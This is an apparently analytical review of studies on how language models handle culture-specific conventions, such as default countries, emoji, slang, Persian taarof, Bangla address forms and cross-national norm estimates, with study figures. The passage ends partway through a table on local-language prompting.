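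A model's overall score is a poor measure of adaptation, because most of the ten countries share the same units. A program that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. How much a model's score rises as clues accumulate is a better measure.

People make mistakes at this too. Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous 15 years to play the part of the chatbot. These participants chose the right unit in 91% of conversations with a user from that country, but in only 75% of the American conversations that the researchers mixed in as a check. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who got most answers wrong.

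Emoji use has no official standard, so it is closer to the two subjective topics in the same study, which were whether a user would call 6 pm "afternoon" or "evening" and what counts as "a few". On these topics, the models' answers varied more between countries as clues accumulated. But adding "I am from" and a country to an otherwise neutral conversation changed the answer in only 2.6% of cases for Qwen 32B, 7.3% for Gemma 31B and 8.6% for Gemini. The researchers had no measurements of what people in each country would answer, so these percentages could be too low, too high or about right.

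Another reason not to apply the result directly to emoji is that a French user who shops at Fnac almost certainly wants Celsius but may not want hearts. In the Kika keyboard data, four out of five messages from France contained no emoji. A model that added hearts because the user mentioned a French shop would be assuming that one person shares a national preference.

### Which country fills the gap

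When a conversation held no clues to the user's country, the models in the units study mostly declined to guess it. When they did guess, they most often chose the United States, and Qwen 32B named it 94% of the time. Yet the models gave prices mainly in dollars but temperatures and distances mainly in metric units, which is contrary to American usage. A model can thus default to one culture for money and another for temperature, and its estimates of social norms may be similarly mixed when a prompt names no society.

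Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, looked for defaults on a much larger scale. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What is the role of neighbors?", on 66 subjects and translated them into 24 languages. No question named a place, and they instructed the model to be brief and choose a place itself. GPT-4o mini then listed the countries named or implied in the answers, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

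The eight models were Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek V3.2, Magistral Small, Command R, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Several are small and some date from 2024, so the results apply better to cheap, rather old models than to the strongest current ones.

Most answers went to countries where the question's language is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini, and from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese, which is spoken in north-eastern India. The language is therefore a fairly strong clue for someone who writes in Greek or Japanese, but a weak one for someone who writes in English, which is official in countries as different as India and the United States.

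Once the researchers excluded those countries, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, with a tie between them for Gemini. The title's "obsessed" is a strong word for the data as a whole, since mentions of Japan amounted to about 3% to 9% of the answers, depending on the model. It is easier to justify in English, where the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers, nearly as often as all the countries where English is official combined. Japan's lead also depended on the subject. The United States came ahead on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

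These answers are better evidence of which examples models choose than of which conventions they follow. The prompt told them to pick a place, and a person told to pick one for a question about traditional dances might also choose somewhere famous for them. A model that names Japan in a quarter of its English answers may not write like people in Japan, and the study gives no evidence that it would use sweat-drop emoji to show that it was in a hurry.

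*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* seems at odds with the many studies that find an American default, which may be partly because the studies ask different kinds of questions. *Location Not Found* (2026) examines questions whose answers depend on an unstated place, such as the user's international phone code. On government, infrastructure and language, models often answered for the United States, scoring about 0.23 to 0.30 on the paper's measure of American bias. On leisure and culture, the score was only 0.07, but the models strongly favoured the most populous country that shares the question's language. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming a country.

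Emoji surely belong with leisure and culture. If the same default applies to them, a model answering a user in Portugal would tend to follow Brazilian emoji habits, even if its Portuguese is fluent. The two countries fell into different groups in the Kika data.

### Before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with the chat versions developers made from them. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the answers spread across countries. It is 1 if every country gets an equal share and 0 if one country gets all the answers. Among four countries, for example, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.68.

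Entropy was lower after post-training in seven of the eight pairs. It fell most in Mistral 7B, from 0.81 to 0.63, and rose slightly in the smaller of the two Gemma 2 models, from 0.70 to 0.71. OLMo's developers also release versions from partway through post-training, so the researchers could see when the change happened. In OLMo 2 7B, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, and was 0.64 at the end of post-training.

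At the same time, six of the eight chat models named more countries than their base versions. Llama 3.1 8B went from 109 countries to 174, but its entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66, which means its answers were more concentrated on a few countries. Similarly, a chat model might produce more emoji conventions than its base version while using the dominant ones a larger share of the time.

The researchers compared the models only in English. They gave the base models a sentence to complete but asked the chat models a question, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. The sudden drop at one stage in the OLMo result makes post-training a likely cause of the concentration, but it doesn't show what in the example answers produces it.

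### Which emoji models choose and overuse

The studies of default countries compare countries but don't count emoji. Two recent studies count the emoji that models choose, but neither compares countries.

In the first, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, needed emoji labels to train a more empathetic chatbot. They had four models read 99,556 utterances from English conversations about emotional situations and choose exactly one emoji for each. The models had to choose from a list of 136 emoji that at least one of three human screeners thought could express a feeling or an attitude. Every model left some of the list unused:

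| Model | Never chosen, of 136 | Never chosen, without duplicates, of 126 | Chosen 1 to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 21 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 8 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 3 | 19 |

The third column gives the fairer comparison because it leaves out ten entries that were variants of other emoji, which the researchers merged. By that count, Gemini left only three emoji unused in nearly 100,000 choices, while DeepSeek left 21 unused. The models evidently differ a good deal, even with the same list and the same utterances.

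We can't tell from the table whether this is narrower than human usage, because people also concentrate on a few favourites, as the Kika users did. Nobody labelled all 99,556 utterances by hand, so there is no human count to compare with the models' counts.

Jin and colleagues ran a small comparison in which three people chose emoji for 120 of the utterances from the same list. The overlap between their choices and the models' averaged 0.449, where 1 would mean identical distributions. Much of this gap may be ordinary variation in taste, because the people also disagreed with each other. The three never all chose the same emoji, and for 81 of the 120 utterances they chose three different ones.

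In a separate check, people reviewed 1,297 of the models' choices in context, and a majority of reviewers rejected only three. Together with the counts, this shows a limit of judging messages one at a time, because a reader who sees one suitable emoji cannot tell that the model would pick the same few for everyone. A model could omit an emoji that matters in one country and still pass nearly every such review, because some other emoji is almost always acceptable.

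The *EmoStance* models labelled other people's messages and had to use an emoji every time, so the study doesn't show how often they would add one unprompted. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to ordinary writing. They had models reply to posts on X in place of 1,186 real users who had replied to the same posts and had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. The model got either just a score for the user's political leaning or the user's username, profile text and 30 past posts. The six models were larger and smaller versions of Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek.

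About 12.5% of the human posts contained an emoji, while over 49% of Mistral's imitations did. The overuse was generally worse when the models had the person's past posts, even though 30 real posts are good evidence of how often somebody uses emoji. The models seem to have picked up which symbols went with a person's politics but not how rarely the person used them. The prompt told them to reply "according to your profile", which may have encouraged them to play up the person's identity.

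The excess was greatest for emoji with political associations. The rainbow, which Americans link with progressive views, appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's posts as in the human ones. Because ratios are easily inflated when an emoji is rare, the increase from 12.5% to 49% is the more reliable finding. Nudo and colleagues attribute the overuse to the way training rewards tokens that predict the text around them, but didn't test that explanation.

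The study compares Democrats, Republicans and neutral users, all of whom were taking part in American politics. It shows that models can overuse a group's symbols when they imitate its members. A natural next step is to test whether a model imitating French people overuses the croissant emoji in the same way. This test would need posts from real French users as a baseline.

### Effects on the people who read and write

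If a model's habits suit one country better than another, people in the two countries should respond to them differently. Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing ChatGPT transcripts with and without emoji to 394 American and 401 Chinese participants. The emoji had no detectable effect on the Chinese participants' ratings.

Chinese users' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for emoji in a chatbot's replies to raise them, so the results don't establish that emoji make no difference to these users. Suppose, with invented figures, that emoji make everyone like a reply better by half a point on a seven-point scale. If Americans rate the plain version 5.0, they rate the version with emoji 5.5, and the study detects the difference. If four in five Chinese participants already give the plain version a 7, only the remaining fifth can raise their rating, and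 the average goes up by just 0.1, even though both groups reacted to the emoji in the same way.

Asking participants which of the two versions they prefer would be a more sensitive test. Even so, ratings near the top of the scale had plenty of room to fall, so a strong dislike of emoji would have been visible. The Chinese result is therefore evidence against a large negative effect, but much weaker evidence about whether there is a positive one.

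With writing assistants, people may end up sending the model's conventions under their own names. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived all their lives in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

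The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising the average similarity between texts on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers also trained a simple program to tell the two groups' texts apart. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60.0% on the emails alone. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the program could barely distinguish them. Since the emails contained no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, this is the best evidence in the study that style changed as well as subject.

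The content changed too, though the numbers are small. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared in three of the essays by the 36 Indians who had suggestions, and in none by the 24 who wrote unaided. Descriptions of the Diwali festival also became vaguer with suggestions. One participant without them wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who had them accepted phrases about family gatherings and warmth.

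GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once a participant's own text had established an Indian context, so its default mattered most at the start of a task. But participants were also most sceptical then, accepting 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian writing more American, but the suggestions may instead have made everyone's writing more like GPT-4o's. Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards that of unaided Americans (a standardised effect of 0.22) more than they moved Americans' writing towards that of unaided Indians (0.12). But the model also produced more of the Indians' text (53%) than of the Americans' (42%), so greater use of the same neutral style could account for some of the difference. Suggestions also made the texts within each country more alike, as any shared source of phrases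 would. A comparison with essays that GPT-4o wrote alone would help to separate the two explanations.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment, but later work supports part of it. In the original study, Indians accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues also found this difference. A higher acceptance rate gives a model more influence over Indian writers, whatever style it pushes them towards, but it doesn't establish that the style is American. Neither the original experiment nor the later work measured emoji.

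## Slang, politeness and the expression of emotion

Emoji might be a special case, since they have no official meanings and people seldom write down how they use them. Dictionaries, grammars and guidebooks describe many slang terms, forms of address and polite refusals, which consist of ordinary words. If models still default to one dominant pattern for these, the problem isn't limited to emoji.

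### Slang

In Australia a "maggot bag" is a meat pie, and in India to "prepone" a meeting is to move it earlier. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, collected 313 such expressions from Australian English and 64 from Indian English, and one native speaker of each variety checked the list. They removed each expression from example sentences and had seven language models fill the gap. Some sentences came from Urban Dictionary, a site where users define slang, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest.

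When the models could write anything, they supplied the missing expression about 2% of the time. Telling the four newer models that the answer was Australian or Indian slang raised this only to 4%. When the models had four options to choose from, they averaged 49% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose correctly more often for Indian slang (54%) than for Australian (44%).

The 2% score is less bad than it looks, because only the exact expression counted as correct and many gaps have several good answers. No Australians or Indians did the task, so we don't know how often a person would have chosen the same expression. When the missing expression was "maggot bag", the model OLMo 2 wrote "pie". Dilsiz and colleagues call this error "literalisation", but the model couldn't have taken the slang literally, because the slang was missing from the text. It filled the gap with a plain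 word for the same thing, as many Australians would.

The multiple-choice scores are more informative, though the wrong options were random slang from the same country and some were easy to rule out. In a sentence about someone bitten by something, the correct answer was "mossie" (mosquito), and the wrong options included "ripping" and "munted", which don't fit the grammar. The gap between the two countries is also uncertain, because it is based on only 64 Indian expressions and because "prepone" is much easier to guess from its parts than "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock" (not very bright).

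Dilsiz and colleagues also sorted 120 of OLMo's worst answers. In 35 cases the model kept the meaning but lost the slang. In the other 85 it changed the meaning or wrote something unrelated, such as "34" for "amber fluid" (beer). These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that most errors came from missing the regional expression rather than the meaning. But the sample exaggerates how often the model lost the meaning, because the researchers picked the answers least similar to the target.

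All seven models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the oldest dates from 2018. The best, Qwen3 4B, already chose correctly for 80% of the Indian and 59% of the Australian gaps in the sentences Gemini wrote. These results are therefore a poor guide to the much larger models most people use.

### Ritual politeness in Iran

In Iran, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is an example of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, decline things they want and play down compliments.

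Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 short role-plays. Persian etiquette calls for taarof in 70% of them and makes it out of place in the rest. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each reply showed the behaviour that books and articles on taarof describe, and agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50. Three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the same scenarios:

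| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (raised with Persian abroad) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models did about as well as people with no background in the culture. Their high scores in the last column may not reflect any knowledge of Iran, since anyone who takes every offer literally will do well there. Native speakers missed nearly a fifth of the expected answers, so 100% isn't a sensible target.

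A program that rates general politeness scored 84.5% of Llama's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the Persian expectation. For example, "That's very kind, thank you" is a courteous reply in English to a driver who declines payment, but Persian etiquette expects the passenger to insist on paying.

Models also gave some correct replies for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o insisted on paying a woman's restaurant bill, explaining that men customarily pay, but taarof calls for insisting no matter who made the offer. The model met the taarof expectation in 43.6% of scenarios with a woman and 30.9% of matching scenarios with a man, so a gender stereotype can raise a model's score on an Iranian convention.

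Switching the prompts from English to Persian raised DeepSeek's score on the scenarios that call for taarof from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Yet removing "in Iran" from the English version hardly changed the larger models' scores. They had evidently learned much of the convention but didn't apply it in English, even when the prompt named the country.

Adding 12 worked examples to the prompt also helped, raising Llama's score on these scenarios from 37% to 58%. Training it on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies raised the score to 79%. The data can't quite rule out that the trained model learned to refuse everything. Its score where taarof is out of place did rise, from 63% to 70%, but the test set had only 27 such scenarios, so the improvement amounts to two replies.

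### Forms of address

Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, has three words for "you", where English has one. *Apni* is for elders, people in authority and strangers, *tumi* is for peers and, politely, for people of lower standing, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children.

*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models from 2024 and 2025 short scenes in Bangla and asked which form of address fitted. Where native speakers accepted two pronouns, either counted as correct. Combined scores for pronouns, kinship terms and titles ranged from 46% for Llama 3 8B to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about 35% for guessing. The models tended to be too formal, especially when an elder was speaking to someone younger.

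Models were not ceremonious enough in the Iranian scenarios and too ceremonious in the Bangladeshi ones. Gohari Sadr and colleagues blame a bias towards Western directness, which would explain the first error but not the second. Both errors are consistent with a model that behaves like a polite stranger, thanking people for offers and using the respectful pronoun. That manner suits an assistant talking to a user it knows nothing about, but in these tests it has to speak as somebody's grandmother or passenger.

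Korean raises a similar problem, because speakers mark their relationship to the listener in sentence endings. *LoCar* (2026) tests eleven models as in-car assistants and includes three of the language's six traditional speech levels. An assistant's relationship to a driver is fairly stable, so such a test covers a narrower range of relationships than scenes between relatives, colleagues and strangers would.

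### Written laughter and text faces

Spanish speakers type laughter as *jajaja* and Brazilians as *kkkk*. Thais type *55555* because the Thai word for five sounds like "ha". No published study appears to have tested whether models use these spellings, or Japanese text faces such as (^_^), with the right readers.

The closest evidence is about when to laugh. In *Why Do We Laugh?*, Inoue, Elmers and colleagues (2025) had several people mark the points in Japanese text chats where laughter would be natural, then gave GPT-4o the same task. It scored 43% on F1, which combines the share of the right points a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. A model that found 38% of the points and was right half the time would get the same score. GPT-4o was evidently poor at this in 2025, but the result doesn't show how it would have spelled the laugh.

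### Which emotions people show

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 people from an earlier survey of European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans. The participants had rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express each of twelve emotions in four everyday situations. The survey included both "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which tie people to others, and "disengaging" ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. Mexicans and Chileans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while European Americans said the reverse.

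The researchers had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B answer the survey as a member of each group. All six rated engaging emotions higher for every group, which reversed the actual pattern for the Americans. Five of the six even portrayed European Americans as expressing engaging emotions more strongly than Latin Americans do.

This fits poorly with the usual explanation that models do worst on cultures with little text in their training data, since few groups have more than Americans. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards models for being warm and positive, and that this carries over into how they portray Americans. They didn't test the idea, which would require comparing models before and after post-training.

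The models also repeated themselves. From the share p of answers at each point on the scale, the researchers calculated the effective number of ratings in use:

N = exp(−Σ p log p)

N is 6 if all six ratings are equally common and 2 if the answers split evenly between two. For the American role, N averaged 2.8 among the models and 4.9 among people. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the survey's participants were different individuals, whereas each model played the same unnamed American 190 times and could reasonably give a typical answer each time. Raising the temperature made Qwen's answers more varied but less like people's.

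Some results changed when the researchers asked the models directly which group would be more expressive. In the survey, Latin Americans were the more expressive group overall. Gemini's ratings showed the opposite, but it chose Latin Americans 86% of the time when asked directly. Qwen's ratings put the groups in the correct order, but it then chose Latin Americans only 2% of the time. A model's answer to a general question about a culture can therefore contradict what it does when it plays a member of that culture, and either one can be correct.

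### Reading other people's feelings

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a test built from scenarios that may suggest different emotions to people from different cultures. For example, a scene with white lanterns suggests mourning to many people in East Asia, who associate them with funerals, but may seem peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. CEDAR has 1,566 scenarios in each of seven languages, 400 of them with pictures, and the task is to choose one of 14 emotions for each scenario. At least five native speakers labelled each one, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that language.

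Of the 17 models Dai and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 47% on text-only scenarios and 41% on scenarios with pictures. Models usually scored higher in English than in Japanese. On the text-only scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese, while GPT-4o had a smaller gap, with 54% and 43%.

Dai and colleagues used three models to select the scenarios, keeping those where the predicted emotion changed with the language. This left out the easy cases where everyone feels the same, so these figures don't mean that models misjudge feelings half the time in ordinary life. With 14 emotions to choose from, contentment and relief can also both be reasonable answers. Scoring individual native speakers against the majority of their compatriots would give a realistic ceiling for the models' scores.

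### Does the local language help?

Dai and colleagues tested two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and found that giving instructions in Japanese did not reliably help them judge Japanese feelings. On the Japanese scenarios with pictures, Gemma scored 30% with Japanese instructions, 44% with English ones and 39% with Arabic ones. They suggest that matching the languages may amplify stereotypes. Alternatively, Gemma may follow English instructions better, whatever culture they concern, but this would explain the Arabic result only if Gemma also follows Arabic better than Japanese.

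*CuLEmo* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had found something similar with older models. It asked how people in six countries would feel in 400 situations, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping. Most respondents in the United States said they would feel guilty about not tipping, while most in Germany and the United Arab Emirates reported no particular emotion. GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six countries, even when the prompt named the country. Naming the country in an English prompt often worked better than prompting in the local language, but the smaller Ministral 8B scored 72% for Germany with German prompts and 58% with English ones.

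The four studies that varied the language disagree:

| Study | Task | Effect of the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Gohari Sadr and colleagues | Reply to an offer or compliment in Iran | All five models improved, by 11 to 33 points |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Rate emotions as a Mexican or Chilean | All six models matched people less well |
| Dai and colleagues | Name the emotion in Japanese scenarios with pictures | Gemma 3 fell from 44% to 30% |
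| Belay and colleagues | Predict feelings in Ethiopia and Mexico | GPT-4 fell from 54% to 29% in Amharic and was almost unchanged in Spanish |

The Spanish result is the least secure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models have learned more about Latin Americans from English than from Spanish. But English prompts improved results mainly in comparisons between Latin Americans and European Americans, where the European American role was already in English. If a model simply gives lower ratings in Spanish, Latin Americans will look less expressive than European Americans, and putting both roles in English will correct this without any extra cultural knowledge.

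Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. People practise taarof in Persian, often with set phrases, so a model continuing a Persian conversation can draw on many examples of an offer followed by a refusal. Choosing an emotion from a list is more like answering a test question, and models have probably had more practice at that in English. If so, using the local language should help a model follow a convention more than describe it. No one has yet tried both tasks on the same convention.

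### Claude's tone in Arabic

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Anthropic's Claude is warmer and more polite in Arabic. The source is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published that month. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude's website, split equally across 20 languages and three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, dates the sample to two weeks in May. The article's subtitle describes a comparison with other language models, but the study covered only Claude models.

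Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies expressed in each conversation. The researchers then combined values that tend to occur together into four scales, which account for 15% of the variation. One scale runs from warmth to rigour. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas, and most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Arabic replies were also the most deferential.

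Differences in users' requests don't seem to explain this, because the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The last control matters most here because, if Arabic speakers write more warmly and Claude merely answers in kind, it should remove most of the difference.

The study doesn't show whether the remaining warmth follows Arabic convention, because Anthropic didn't compare Claude's replies with how Arabic speakers answer one another. Anthropic says it isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable, and suggests local norms and uneven training data as possible causes. If training Claude to behave consistently works best in languages with plenty of data, some of the warmth could be a side effect of having less data in Arabic. The study therefore establishes that Claude's tone varies with the language, but not that it varies in the way local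 people would want.

Arabic has many routine courtesies, so a reply that includes the usual ones may be labelled warm even though an Arabic speaker would find it normal. Native speakers would have to judge whether Claude is warmer than a person would be in the same situation. They would also have to come from several countries, since Moroccans and Saudis may not agree.

The difference can affect people's judgments as well as mood. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

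### Does written discussion explain the differences?

The scores above can't be ranked against each other, because the tests differ in difficulty and in the models they cover. Comparisons within a study are safer, and they give mixed support to the idea that models do best on conventions people have written a lot about.

Taarof provides some support. All five models did best with gifts, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that refusing a gift at first is also customary in China, Japan and Arab countries, so the models' training data probably includes more about it. The evidence from Bangla kinship terms is less clear. Bangla has separate words for a father's brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*), which any dictionary lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 92% of puzzles about such terms, compared with 81% for forms of address, which depend on judging a relationship. But GPT-4o did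 worse on kinship (68%) than on address (79%), perhaps because the kinship puzzles require several steps of reasoning as well as vocabulary.

Other results count against the idea. All six models got Americans' emotions backwards, although there is plenty of written discussion of Americans. The models mostly ignored taarof in English conversations, even though it has its own literature in English. Similarly, GPT models could explain the ironic Chinese smile but tended not to until a prompt mentioned Chinese pop culture. Written discussion may well help a model answer a direct question about a convention without making it follow that convention unasked.

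None of these studies measured how much people have written about each convention, so the explanation remains a guess. Written laughter would be an easy way to test it. Guides to *jajaja* and *55555* are easy to find online, and a model that has learned from them should define both correctly. Researchers could then check whether the model types *kkkk* when it jokes with a Brazilian.

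## How much models shrink the differences between countries

Most tests of slang, politeness or emotion cover too few countries to tell whether a model has learned how countries differ in general. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (September 2026) tested this across 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their study concerns everyday behaviour such as arguing at a party, not writing, but it used recent models and has the broadest human data of any study here.

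The human ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting, eating and crying, are in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library and a job interview. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the 150 resulting scenarios, so a society's average for one scenario typically comes from about 54 people.

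The researchers gave each model the name of a society, a scenario and the scale, and asked it to estimate the average rating. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. They began with GPT-5 and used its results to form two predictions, which they registered in April 2026 before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They predicted that the models would make societies seem more alike than they are, and would identify differences better for behaviour people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

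### The size and the pattern of differences

A model can misjudge how much societies differ, which societies are higher and lower, or both. Compression measures the size of the differences. For each scenario, it is

compression = SD of the model's estimates / SD of the survey averages

where SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely the societies' figures spread around their mean. A value below 1 means the model makes societies too alike. Pattern accuracy is the correlation, across societies, between the model's estimates and the survey averages for the same scenario. Eriksson and colleagues calculated both for each scenario and then averaged over all 150.

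Suppose people in three countries rate flirting on a bus, and three models estimate the ratings (the figures are invented):

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 ranks the countries correctly but makes them too similar. Model 2 has the right spread but ranks the most permissive country as the strictest. Model 3 gets both the order and the spread exactly right even though every estimate is one point too high, so this kind of error has to be measured separately. The four real models all erred in the opposite direction, rating behaviour 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable, on average, than people did.

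### Less than half the measured spread

Eriksson and colleagues found that all four models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and that they identified the pattern only weakly:

| Model | Compression | Pattern accuracy | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
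| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the models did well at a different and much easier task, ranking the 150 scenarios within one society. It is easier because norms vary far more between situations than between societies. People nearly everywhere would rather hear someone laugh at a party than at a funeral, so a model that had learned a single worldwide set of norms would score well in every society. The worldwide emoji ranking is a weak guide to national preferences for the same reason. Good knowledge of one country is also weak evidence that a model knows how countries differ. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a study of American norms by the same team, found that six models estimated ratings of 555 scenarios better than the average person did.

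Random error in the survey makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Each average comes from only about 54 raters, so chance adds to the spread between societies and obscures the pattern. The researchers estimated this error by splitting each society's respondents in half and comparing the halves. After they corrected for it, compression was 0.47 to 0.54 and pattern accuracy was 0.26 to 0.40, so chance explains only a small part of either result.

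The models' answers were too similar only between societies. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so they were not simply avoiding the ends of the scale.

Some compression is sensible when a model predicts national differences poorly. Someone with no idea how countries differ would make the smallest errors by giving them all the same estimate. More generally, if a forecaster's estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, they minimise their squared errors by spreading the estimates 0.3 times as widely as the truth. By that standard, the models' estimates weren't compressed enough. Stretching them to match the survey would fix the compression score but make the estimates less accurate on average. The weak pattern accuracy is the more serious problem because rescaling can't put the countries in the right order.

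Compression also appears in research on broader values. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed Gemma 4 31B's answers on a map of national values based on the World Values Survey. When they asked it to answer as an average person from a named country, its answers moved towards that country's position but consistently fell short of it.

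### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The correlations behind the average differ widely between behaviours. For GPT-5, pattern accuracy was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

The survey also asked some participants why someone might disapprove of a behaviour. The more often they answered that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the better the models identified which societies accepted it. This link remained after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed on each scenario, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54.

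Eriksson and colleagues suggest that training data represents cultural differences in vulgarity better because people write about them more explicitly. That fits the idea that models do best on conventions with plenty of written discussion, but nobody measured the discussion here either. Attitudes to kissing and flirting may instead follow a country's general moral outlook. The Global Study found that people in societies that put personal liberty and care above loyalty, authority and purity were more tolerant of vulgar behaviour. A model could therefore rank countries by their reputation for conservatism and do fairly well on kissing without having learned anything specific about it. The same ranking would help little with talking or newspapers. The study covers only 15 behaviours, which is too few to distinguish the two explanations.

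### Richer and poorer societies

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. After removing each society's overall offset, the researchers found correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Most of this link disappeared when they adjusted for two features of the survey ratings, so the correlations alone are not strong evidence that models represent rich countries better.

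The analysis adjusted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its average ratings varied from scenario to scenario. Because the models exaggerated the contrasts between scenarios, their estimates fitted best where people's ratings were widely spread, which was more common in developed societies. After adjustment, a weak link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini, but there was no clear link for GPT-5.4 or Claude. The spread of ratings is closely related to development (0.71), so the data can't show how much of the original link reflects the models' better knowledge of developed societies.

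On another of the researchers' measures, every model did better for Asian societies than for Western ones. When people in a Western society rated a scenario one point above the average for all societies, the models' estimates rose by only 0.18 to 0.29 points. For Asian societies, they rose by 0.26 to 0.44 points.

### Asking in the local language

The main prompts were in English, although the survey's participants had answered in local languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios with the survey's own translations:

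| Model | Pattern accuracy, English | Pattern accuracy, local language | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23% |
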